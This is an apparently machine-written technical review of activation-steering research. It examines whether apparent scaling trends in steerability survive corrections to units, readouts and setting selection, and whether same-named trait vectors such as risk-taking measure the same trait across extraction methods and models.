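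Self-correction is better evidence of real resistance, because a difference in units cannot explain it. But only one model corrected itself at a substantial rate, and McKenzie and colleagues cannot separate the effect of size from those of architecture and training. Self-correction also cannot explain the decline in Llama 2, because a model that answers with a single letter has no chance to correct itself.

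Later studies increasingly set the steering strength relative to the activations. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) makes the added vector a fixed fraction of each activation's own norm. Wu and colleagues, who discuss the Llama 2 result, warn that steering without such a correction can produce an apparent decline or rise with model size.

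## Steering Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B: a scaling trend that disappears

The Llama studies differed in models, tasks and scoring, so it is hard to tell which choice caused their disagreement. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues varied such choices within one series, the base versions of Qwen3 from 0.6B to 14B. One set of choices made steerability appear to rise with size, another made it look erratic, and a third produced no detectable trend. They steered toward concepts such as Paris, Einstein and freedom, not character traits.

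### How to produce a rising trend

Wu and colleagues built a direction for Paris by averaging the activations over a few English and Chinese sentences about the city and subtracting the average over ten neutral sentences. They then added the direction while the model read a neutral prompt, and measured how much more likely words about Paris became. Every model read the same sentences and the measurement used no judge, so a small model's weaker writing or a judge's errors could not affect the result.

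The uncorrected pipeline adds the raw direction $d$ at a fixed layer, with the same raw coefficient in every model. It measures the gain in the probability of the target's first token, which rose at every step from 0.6B to 14B. If the five values were in random order, they would rise at every step only 1 time in 120, so noise alone is an unlikely explanation.

Differences in steering strength are an obvious possible cause of the steady rise, but they would not be expected to produce it on their own. The raw direction was between 0.12 and 0.27 times as long as the typical activation, so the same coefficient pushed one model more than twice as hard as another. However, this ratio showed no clear dependence on model size.

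The first-token probability is a more likely explanation because its rise depends on its value before steering. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of "Paris" by 20 in two models. If the word's probability was 0.1% in the first model and 2% in the second, it rises to about 2% and 29%. The gains are about 2 and 27 percentage points, even though steering had the same effect on the odds. A larger model may well start with a higher probability if it is better at working out what kind of word the prompt calls for.

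### Relative strength and a matched control

Like Nadaf, Wu and colleagues used relative strength to correct the size of the push, setting the added vector's norm to a fraction $c$ of the residual norm. The length of the raw direction then no longer matters, which is also useful within a single model. In Gemma 2 2B, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found a rank correlation of 0.96 between the length of a concept's vector and how much it disturbed predictions on unrelated prompts.

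For the readout, they replaced the first-token probability with a contrast between the target $T$ and a matched control $C$:

$$\log p(T)-\log p(C)$$

For Paris, the target words are Paris, France, Eiffel and French, and the control is Tokyo. If steering only makes the model more likely to mention cities, both terms rise and the difference hardly changes. The logarithm also largely corrects for unequal starting points. In the invented example, the log-probability of "Paris" rises by 3.0 in the first model and 2.7 in the second.

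A concept passes if its own direction raises the contrast, the control's direction lowers it, and random directions do not raise it. The second test is probably the most demanding, because the Tokyo direction comes from the same kind of sentences as the Paris direction and should disturb the model to a similar degree. Random directions are a weaker control, as in Nadaf's study, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) also warns against matching them on length alone.

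### Choosing the layer and strength

With these corrections in place, Wu and colleagues first steered every model at two thirds of its depth with $c=1$, which makes the added vector as long as the activation. The share of concepts that passed varied erratically and was lowest at 4B and 14B. Those rates apparently come from only eight concepts, so the difference between 0.50 and 0.25 is two concepts, which is weak evidence of a collapse in the larger models.

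As in other steering studies, the effect also peaked at different strengths in different models. Wu and colleagues therefore searched three depths (40%, 60% and 80%) and five strengths (from 0.25 to 4) in each model. They divided 24 concepts into four groups, chose the setting with the largest average effect on three groups, and scored it on the fourth. They repeated this until each group had been held out once.

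| Model | Pass rate at the fixed setting | Pass rate with held-out selection | Average effect with held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The effect (the steered change in the contrast) was significantly above zero in every model. It also stayed above zero in larger models, up to Qwen2.5 72B.

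Scoring on held-out concepts matters because the highest of 15 noisy scores is high partly by chance. If all 15 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would overstate the true effect by about 1.7 standard errors on average. With the six settings that Wu and colleagues tried in models of 24B and above, it would do so by about 1.3. Without held-out scoring, trying more settings on small models than on large ones would therefore inflate the small models' scores more. Held-out scoring removes this bias, but a coarse search can still miss a model's best setting.

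The search selected 80% depth for all five Qwen3 models. This was the deepest option tested, so a later layer might have worked better. The range of strengths is a bigger concern because the lowest was 0.25. In Llama 3.1 8B, at about the same depth, steering with the Paris direction at a strength of 0.2 moved a short story to a Parisian street and kept it fluent. At 0.35, the model only repeated words such as "Parisian" and "France". If Qwen3 behaves similarly, most of the strengths in the search were too high for fluent text, and the selection rule did not penalise the loss of fluency.

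Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as steering strength grows, a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt and depends only on the vector. If the vector is at right angles to the activation, the steered activation has a cosine similarity with the vector of 0.24 at a strength of 0.25, 0.71 at 1 and 0.97 at 4. At the upper end, the contrast therefore mostly measures which words the vector itself makes more likely. The effects are very large. If the logarithms are natural, an effect of 13 multiplies the probability of the target relative to the control by more than 400,000.

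### Which correction removed the trend

Wu and colleagues conclude that the apparent rise depends jointly on raw units, the readout and the fixed setting, and that correcting any one of these removes it. Their follow-up experiment supports only part of this conclusion. It tested all four combinations of raw or relative units with a fixed or held-out setting, and none showed a significant trend. But all four used the target-versus-control contrast as the readout, so the experiment doesn't show whether correcting only the units or only the setting would remove the rise.

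With raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was +0.22 for each doubling in size, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to +0.62. Changing the readout was therefore enough to make the trend non-significant, even with the other two suspected causes still in place. All four combinations replaced the first-token probability, so we cannot tell from them whether correcting the units or the setting alone would have been enough. Separating the effects of the three choices would take eight combinations.

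Even for the readout, "removes" is a strong word, because the interval only just includes zero and a slope that is not significant may not differ much from one that is. The raw pushes may also have been weaker than those in the held-out search. If so, their effects were probably smaller overall, and a slope of +0.22 could be a larger proportional rise than it appears.

### A slope over five models

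With relative strength and held-out selection, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Wu and colleagues obtained the interval by repeatedly resampling the 24 concepts while keeping the same five models. The interval therefore shows how much the slope might change with other concepts, but a claim about size also requires knowing how much it might change with other models of the same sizes.

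The average steering effect rises from 9.4 at 0.6B to 17.2 at 1.7B, then falls to 6.9 at 4B. A smooth effect of size would not produce that pattern, so the models must differ in other ways that matter. They come from separate training runs, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, and each run may have its own quirks.

An ordinary regression on the five averages treats the models as the sample. If $x_i$ is the base-2 logarithm of model $i$'s size and $y_i$ is its average effect, the slope and its standard error are

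$$b=\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2},\qquad \text{SE}(b)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2/(n-2)}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the fitted value. The slope is about 0.30, almost the same as before, but the standard error is about 1.25. With only three degrees of freedom, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on each side, from roughly −3.7 to +4.3. At one end of that interval, the line would rise from about 1 at 0.6B to 21 at 14B. At the other, it would fall from about 21 to 4. The data therefore show no detectable trend, which is much weaker than showing that there is no trend.

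Wu and colleagues also report a slope of +0.31 in their follow-up experiment, but with an interval from −2.87 to +4.05. They attribute the greater width to using three prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the number of prompts should make an interval at most about 1.4 times as wide, but this one is eight times as wide. The wider interval is close to the one from the regression on model averages, so it probably better reflects the uncertainty about the effect of model size.

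Including Qwen3 32B, which had an effect of 4.9, reverses the slope from +0.30 to −0.70. Wu and colleagues left this model out of the trend because they searched fewer settings for it, which may have lowered its effect. Numerical precision is less likely to explain the low effect, since 16-bit and 8-bit weights gave similar results (4.9 and 4.3).

They estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would require three to four times as many concepts or models. But adding concepts would not average out the differences between models. If models of the same size vary as much as these five do, narrowing the interval to 0.3 on each side would take about 350 models. Several training runs at each size would at least show how much of the variation is unrelated to size.

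The other model families show no clearer pattern. Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B had effects of 11.0, 13.1 and 11.0, while Phi fell from 29.4 at 3.8B to 17.8 at 14B. Among models of 8B and 9B, the effect ranged from 7.0 in Ministral to 21.0 in Gemma 2. This range is much larger than any size trend in the Qwen3 series, and differences in tokenisers and post-training may contribute to it.

The rise in the Pythia models, which seemed to contradict the decline in Llama 2, is also uncertain. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* used raw vectors and the probability of a single target token, much like the uncorrected Qwen3 pipeline. From the smallest model to the largest, the average gains were 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037, so the second smallest model, at 410M, had the highest gain. The same regression gives a gain of about 0.3 percentage points per doubling of model size, with an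 interval from −0.4 to +1.1.

### Equal relative strength can be an unequal dose

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* used relative strength in October 2026, and two more studies did so in November. *How Far Can You Steer?* reported it alongside raw coefficients, and *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* measured it in units of the average residual norm at the steered layer.

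*Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) shows that raw coefficients can be misleading. It needed a coefficient of 60 in Qwen but only 2 in Llama to reach the same relative strength, about 0.14, at which the effects were qualitatively similar. The paper attributes much of the difference to running Qwen with 4-bit weights, which it says raised the residual norm at layer 10 to about 430, compared with about 50 in 16-bit models. If so, the same raw coefficient would be much weaker relative to the residual norm in a large model that had to run at low precision.

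Relative strength also partly predicts how much steering damages a model. Across 56 settings in four models, *How Far Can You Steer?* found a rank correlation of 0.82 between relative strength and how much steering worsened the models' predictions of ordinary text.

However, Wu and colleagues caution that equal relative strength does not guarantee an equal functional dose, or effect on what the model computes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) report an example in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. At a relative strength of 0.1, steering changed next-word predictions on neutral text about 100 times as much in Gemma 3 12B as in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, so they had to reduce Gemma's strength to 0.01 to get comparable side effects.

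A likely reason is that most of Gemma's residual norm varies little between inputs. Sadeghi and Becker report the average variance per coordinate among texts of the same class. Multiplying this variance by the hidden dimension and taking the square root gives the typical spread of the activations. The figures in the table are rough because the published values are rounded.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
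|---|---|---|
| Residual norm | 10 | 40,000 |
| Length of the push at relative strength 0.1 | 1 | 4,000 |
| Typical spread of the activations | 6.4 | 3,900 to 5,200 |
| Push as a fraction of the spread | 0.16 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

The same relative strength was therefore five to six times as large a push in Gemma, measured against the normal variation between texts. When pushes are small, side effects grow with the square of the push, so they would be roughly 25 to 40 times as large in Gemma. This explains much of the hundredfold difference, but not all of it.

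Some studies avoid this problem by using a natural difference between activations as the unit of steering strength. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a vision-language model and uses the distance between its average activations for frightening and neutral scenes as one unit. The full residual norm was about seven times as large, so using it as the unit would have pushed the model far beyond any contrast in the data. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) uses a fraction of the model's typical contrast between medical topics. It also counts how many outputs changed at all, which distinguishes pushes too weak to do anything from those that changed the output without the intended effect. For persona vectors, though, one unit would be a weaker push in a model that only partly follows the trait prompts.

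Another approach is to match the side effect itself. Sadeghi and Becker measure it as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering, on sentences unrelated to the target. A KL divergence of zero means that the probabilities did not change. For a small push of strength $c$ along a direction $v$,

$$\text{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,c^2\,v^\top F v$$

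where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the probabilities are to movement in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of $v^\top F v$, which is why *SteerCheck* (2026) matches KL divergence instead of length. Researchers could steer each model at several strengths and compare trait scores at the same KL divergence.

However, if a larger model really is more resistant to every kind of push, matching the side effect will hide that resistance, because the larger model will need a stronger push to reach the same KL divergence. Equal KL divergence on neutral text also does not guarantee equal disruption to a conversation or a calculation. In Qwen2.5-7B, *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) found that the strongest push that kept accuracy on a multiplication task within 5 points of normal was 1% of the residual norm, whereas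 Qwen2.5-14B still wrote coherent text at 30% in Nadaf's experiments.

### From concepts to persona vectors

The problem with raw units applies to any added vector, including a persona vector. The layer that worked best for concepts probably does not carry over to traits. Steering towards words such as "Paris" worked best at 80% depth in all five Qwen3 models, but Zeng and colleagues found that trait steering in Qwen3-8B most often worked best at layer 20 of 36. In the four models of *How Far Can You Steer?*, steering behaviours such as sycophancy worked best between 35% and 70% depth. Late layers may suit a concept tied to a few words better than a trait expressed over a whole answer, because they are close to the next-word prediction.

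The steering strength would also need a different selection rule. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built trait vectors from system prompts and found that very strong steering made trait-related words the most likely next tokens, including "murderous" and "terror" for evil and "brilliant" and "absolutely" for sycophancy. A readout based on such words could count this as success even if the model could no longer write a sentence. For a trait, it makes more sense to choose the setting with the highest trait score among those that keep the text usable. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does this for the Big Five traits and emotions, requiring scores above 85% for both fluency and following the prompt.

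*How Far Can You Steer?* provides good evidence that held-out selection works for behaviours too. It chose the layer and strength on one set of questions, with a limit on how far scores on three ability tests could fall, then kept both settings fixed for new questions. The average gain was 0.125 on the first set and 0.124 on the new one. Random directions had almost no effect, even when they disturbed unrelated predictions as much as the steering vector did. For sycophancy, steering also raised the judge's score for free text from 2.29 to 2.77 on a scale from 0 to 4. All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of model size.

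Holding out questions to test the chosen settings is also more practical for persona vectors than holding out traits, because a study with seven traits has too few to set any aside. It also lets researchers choose a different layer for each trait, which may matter if the sycophancy and humour vectors work best at different layers.

The lack of a detectable size trend for concepts is weak evidence about traits. Wu and colleagues used base models, which have not had the post-training that shapes a chat model's traits. They also used fixed sentences, so larger models gained no advantage from following instructions better. Either difference could mean that persona vectors show a size trend, real or artificial, where concepts did not. The concepts closest to traits were abstract ones such as freedom and justice, which had an average effect of 7.5 in Qwen3 8B, compared with 20.4 for objects.

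Testing more traits would add limited evidence about the effect of size. If the 4B model in a series happened to be hard to steer for reasons unrelated to its size, most of the seven traits would score low on it for the same reason. Researchers can average the trait scores within each model and fit the line to those averages, or use a statistical model that allows for differences between both traits and models. Either way, a study of five sizes has only five independent observations about size.

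## Nine vectors for risk-taking: whether the same name means the same trait

Comparing models of different sizes assumes that vectors with the same name measure the same trait. Kocielnik and colleagues found reason to doubt this even within a single model. In October 2026 they built risk-taking vectors by nine methods in each of four models. Most of the vectors that changed a model's self-reported appetite for risk did not change how much risk it took.

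### What each vector changed

The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B. They measured behaviour with two psychology tasks, in which a player decides how many cards to turn over or how far to pump up a balloon. Going further can earn more but risks a loss. They measured self-report with two questionnaires. The BFI-44 covers general personality, and they scored its answers against the profile of a typical risk-taker. DOSPERT asks directly how willing someone is to do risky things. The researchers took all results from the probabilities of the possible answers, so they used no judge.

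A vector's swing is the difference between the results of adding it and subtracting it at the same strength. Swings are measured in standard deviations of the swings from eight random directions. A vector passed if its swing was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, in the intended direction. The table gives the median swing for each family of methods.

| Source of the vector | Methods | Behavioural tests passed | Behaviour | Self-report |
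|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 2 | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices in the task | 2 | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 3 | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles that never mention risk | 2 | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The behaviour and self-report columns don't share a unit, because random directions may disturb one kind of answer more than the other. However, the pattern was the same in raw log-odds.

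One of the three description-based methods follows the persona-vector recipe and failed all eight of its behavioural tests. This was the simplified variant without a judge, so a filtered vector might do better. But the other four methods based on descriptions or profiles also failed every behavioural test, and raising the strength to eight times the main setting did not help.

The vectors from the model's own choices had the opposite weakness. They changed behaviour strongly in the task they came from but had only 7% of that effect in the other task. A vector from the card task therefore seems to represent something closer to "turn over more cards" than a general willingness to take risks. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) had already derived a risk vector from a model's measured choices.

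Only the task instructions affected both behaviour and self-report, and much of their behavioural effect came from wording. One instruction told the model to "flip as many cards as possible", which could simply make larger numbers more likely. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for such shortcuts, including quantities and response formats, and removed them from the vectors. The instruction vectors then kept 32% of their behavioural effect, while the vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

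When the researchers added a behaviour vector to a self-report vector, the model's self-described and actual risk-taking moved in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Reversing the vector did not reduce how often the intended result occurred in Qwen, but reduced it by 29 percentage points in Ministral. Models of similar size can therefore differ in how closely self-description and behaviour are linked.

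If a risk-taking vector raised questionnaire scores more in a 70B model than in a 7B one, the result might show only that the larger model's self-description is easier to change, rather than that it has a stronger disposition to take risks. All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether self-description and behaviour become more closely linked as models grow.

### A trait vector from the default persona

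The meaning of a vector can also depend on which persona the model adopts. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) re-extracted trait vectors after prompting models to adopt different personas. The models represented the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently under different personas. These differences matched differences in how steering affected behaviour and in how well probes (simple classifiers that read a trait from activations) worked.

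Suppose showing a trait moves the activation by 10 units in any persona, but the direction under a second persona has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the direction under the default assistant. Projecting onto the default assistant's vector will then give 10 units for the assistant's answers and 6 for the second persona's. If a large model always stays in the assistant persona and a small one switches to the second persona in half of its answers, their average readings will be 10 and 8. The small model will appear to have 20% less of the trait, although both show it equally.

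The difference can also arise during extraction. When told to be cruel, a model with a firmly established assistant persona might write as an assistant acting cruel, while another might continue the text as a cruel character. Both answers could score 90 for cruelty, but the first model's vector would represent a performance and the second model's a character. Using the same prompts in both models would not prevent this.

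Personas do seem to share some of their representations. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, then trained a probe to predict the default assistant's preferences from activations. An "evil" persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.146), but the probe's predictions correlated positively with the evil persona's preferences (+0.243). If the probe had learned only what the assistant likes, that second correlation should have been about −0.146 too.

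In Gemma, steering with the same vector changed choices under all six personas tested. On average, the chance of choosing the favoured task rose from about 5% to 95% between the two ends of the strength range. The effect on open-ended answers depended on the persona: the vector appeared to make the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect of that kind on the assistant. The vector seems to represent something like "what the current character favours", so it has the same function across personas but different content.

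These results are compatible with the ICML study. A general sense of preference may carry over between personas better than a specific trait such as assertiveness, and a correlation of 0.243 leaves most of the evil persona's preferences unexplained. Researchers could check for the problem in a series of models by extracting each trait under the default assistant and under two or three fixed personas, then comparing the cosines between those vectors at each size. If the cosines are much lower in the small model, its default vector represents the trait less well in other contexts.

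### One direction with four effects

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. Steering usually relies on the assumption that adding more of a vector produces more of the same trait. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) constructed a counterexample to this assumption by training a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks when added at four different lengths. One task was writing with negative sentiment. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered toward their own task, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third one.

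If persona vectors behaved like this, choosing a separate strength for each model could change which trait the researchers were measuring. The same vector might produce boldness at one strength and carelessness at another.

An obvious reply is that Hewitt's vectors were trained by gradient descent to have several unrelated effects, whereas a persona vector is the difference between two averages. Nothing in that calculation favours a vector with such effects. Hewitt also acknowledges that additive steering and linear probes often work well.

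Hewitt rejects the distinction between natural and trained vectors because averages of activations in thousands of dimensions are odd objects too, and trained vectors often steer better with less damage to the text. Hewitt invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and objects only to assuming that any given one is.

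As a claim about what usually happens, the reply seems stronger than Hewitt allows, because a search designed to find an unusual vector gives little evidence about how common such vectors are. In Nadaf's experiment with Qwen2.5-14B, misalignment rose steadily with steering strength until the text broke down, with no sign of a switch to another behaviour. The directions that models themselves use also provide some evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron's output contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not establish that averages over many responses mix concepts as rarely, but it gives the idea of a natural direction some concrete meaning.

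Researchers can easily check for the problem by scoring steered answers for several traits at each steering strength and seeing whether the intended trait still changes the most.

### Why successful steering does not identify a representation

Even a vector whose effect grows smoothly need not be the model's own representation of the trait. For a small push, the change in a trait score $r$ is approximately

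$$\Delta r\approx\alpha\,g\cdot v$$

where $g$ is the gradient, which describes how sensitive the score is to movement along each coordinate. Every vector with the same value of $g\cdot v$ has the same effect on the score. In a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096, steering therefore tests one combination of the vector's coordinates and leaves 4,095 others undetermined. A vector with a cosine of 0.25 with $g$ works as well as one that points exactly along $g$, if it is four times as long.

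Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a stronger claim about the whole output. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of sensitivities for the scores of all possible next tokens. If $Jv_0=0$ for some vector $v_0$, then

$$J(v+v_0)=Jv$$

so, to a linear approximation, $v$ and $v+v_0$ produce identical outputs. No steering experiment could then establish which of them the model uses. This does not mean that the difference between two averages is ambiguous, since anyone with the same responses will calculate the same vector. It means that steering cannot confirm that the calculated vector is the right one.

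The proof has a gap, because $J$ changes from prompt to prompt and $v_0$ would have to satisfy the equation for all of them. Language models also have many more possible tokens than coordinates, so there may be no exact solution even for one prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that most directions have almost no effect in practice. They base this on how activations varied over 200 prompts, but 200 activations can vary along at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B would have shown no variation, however the model used them. They acknowledge that they did not verify that these dimensions are the ones that don't affect the output.

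Their experiments support the weaker claim about trait scores better than the stronger one about outputs. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-3B toward five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, then added random vectors at right angles to the steering vector. On average, this changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the next-token scores 85% to 105% as much as steering itself had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama.

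Venkatesh and Kurapath also report that these additions changed the next-token scores less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. Geometry explains much of this difference. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of the same length moves the activation $\sqrt2$ times as far as adding the perpendicular one, so the expected ratio of the two changes is about 0.71. The ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama, so geometry does not fully explain the Llama results.

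Other work has found many different vectors with the same effect. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a 2024 blog post, reports 1,558 vectors that made a 1.8B model write code, all at right angles to one another. An automated search produced them, so the reply to Hewitt applies too. The risk-taking study gives an example without that weakness. One family of vectors came from task instructions and another from the model's own choices, and each kept about 92% of its behavioural effect after Kocielnik and colleagues removed its overlap with the other.

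Two models could therefore show the same 20-point gain for different reasons. The vector might act on a representation of risk in one model and mainly favour larger numbers in the other. Moskvoretskii and colleagues accordingly describe persona vectors as a summary of a representation, not a complete account of the mechanism.

### Testing whether two vectors measure one trait

Different extraction methods should give related vectors if they measure the same trait, but the methods need to differ in more than their wording. In the risk-taking study, the vectors from descriptions and from Big Five profiles overlapped considerably. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed all the other self-report families at once, the description vectors kept only 7% of their effect on self-report and the Big Five vectors kept 33%. Someone who compared only these methods would have found good agreement and missed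 that none of them changed behaviour, so at least one vector should come from the model's own choices.

The pattern of agreement between methods was nearly the same in all four models. The pair of families that two vectors came from explained 60% of the variation in their cosine similarity, while the model explained 0.6%. Repeating this comparison at several sizes would show whether small and large models also share this pattern. If they did not, a single risk-taking score would hide the difference.

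A vector should also predict behaviour that wasn't used to build it. Gilg and colleagues' probe for Gemma correlated at 0.867 with preferences on new tasks and at 0.834 when they held out whole topics. They also trained a probe on a separate text-embedding model, which received the same text but could not reflect Gemma's preferences. Both probes scored harmful answers below harmless ones under the assistant persona, but only Gemma's probe reversed that order under the evil persona. An equivalent test for risk-taking would build the vector from the card task and use it to predict choices in the balloon task, with a text-only baseline for each model size.

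Prediction and steering need separate tests, because a direction can be readable without controlling behaviour. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) test them separately in a study of how people and models take risks after gains and losses. They test whether prompts change the model's choices, whether a linear probe can read the relevant information from its activations, and whether steering changes its choices.

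The vector should affect the named trait more than related ones. Researchers could steer with a risk-taking vector and also measure impulsiveness, optimism and the preference for large numbers. They could then remove the directions for these alternatives, as Kocielnik and colleagues did for shortcuts. If the original effect were 5 points in a small model and 15 in a large one, but 4 in both after the removal, the apparent growth would come from the alternatives. However, removing the preference for large numbers can also remove part of the risk-taking direction, because turning over many cards is part of taking a risk in the card task.

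Researchers could also compare two models without a shared coordinate system by computing the cosines between many trait vectors within each model, then correlating the two tables, as Jeong did with distances between emotions. *The Assistant Axis* assembled a large set of traits. It started with 240, such as dramatic and acerbic, and generated 2,400 responses on each side of every contrast. It kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of responses differed by 50 points or more in trait score. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) compared behaviour instead and found that similar sets of questions were steerable in two different models.

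A high overall correlation could still hide a change in one trait, because only 239 of the 28,680 pairs among 240 traits involve any particular trait. Risk-taking might be close to impulsiveness in a small model and to curiosity in a large one, with almost no effect on the overall correlation. It is therefore better to compare models one trait at a time, using that trait's cosines with the other 239. As with Jeong's passages, repeating the comparison with different prompts in each model would show how much of the agreement comes from shared wording.

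The most direct test would be to transfer a vector from one model to the other. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Key*, show that this can work for facts in 12 base models of 1.5B to 27B parameters. They took one model's activation at "France", applied a rotation and a single scaling factor, and replaced another model's activation at "Germany" with the result. The second model then gave Paris as the capital. The median success rate was 41%, compared with 55% when they used the second model's own activation for "France". More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation and scaling.

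Researchers could fit the rotation on neutral text, use it to transfer the small model's risk-taking vector to the large model, and compare its effects with those of the large model's own vector. They should also transfer vectors for related traits. If the transferred "impulsiveness" vector made the large model take as many risks as the transferred "risk-taking" vector did, a successful transfer would not show that the two models' risk-taking vectors measure the same trait.
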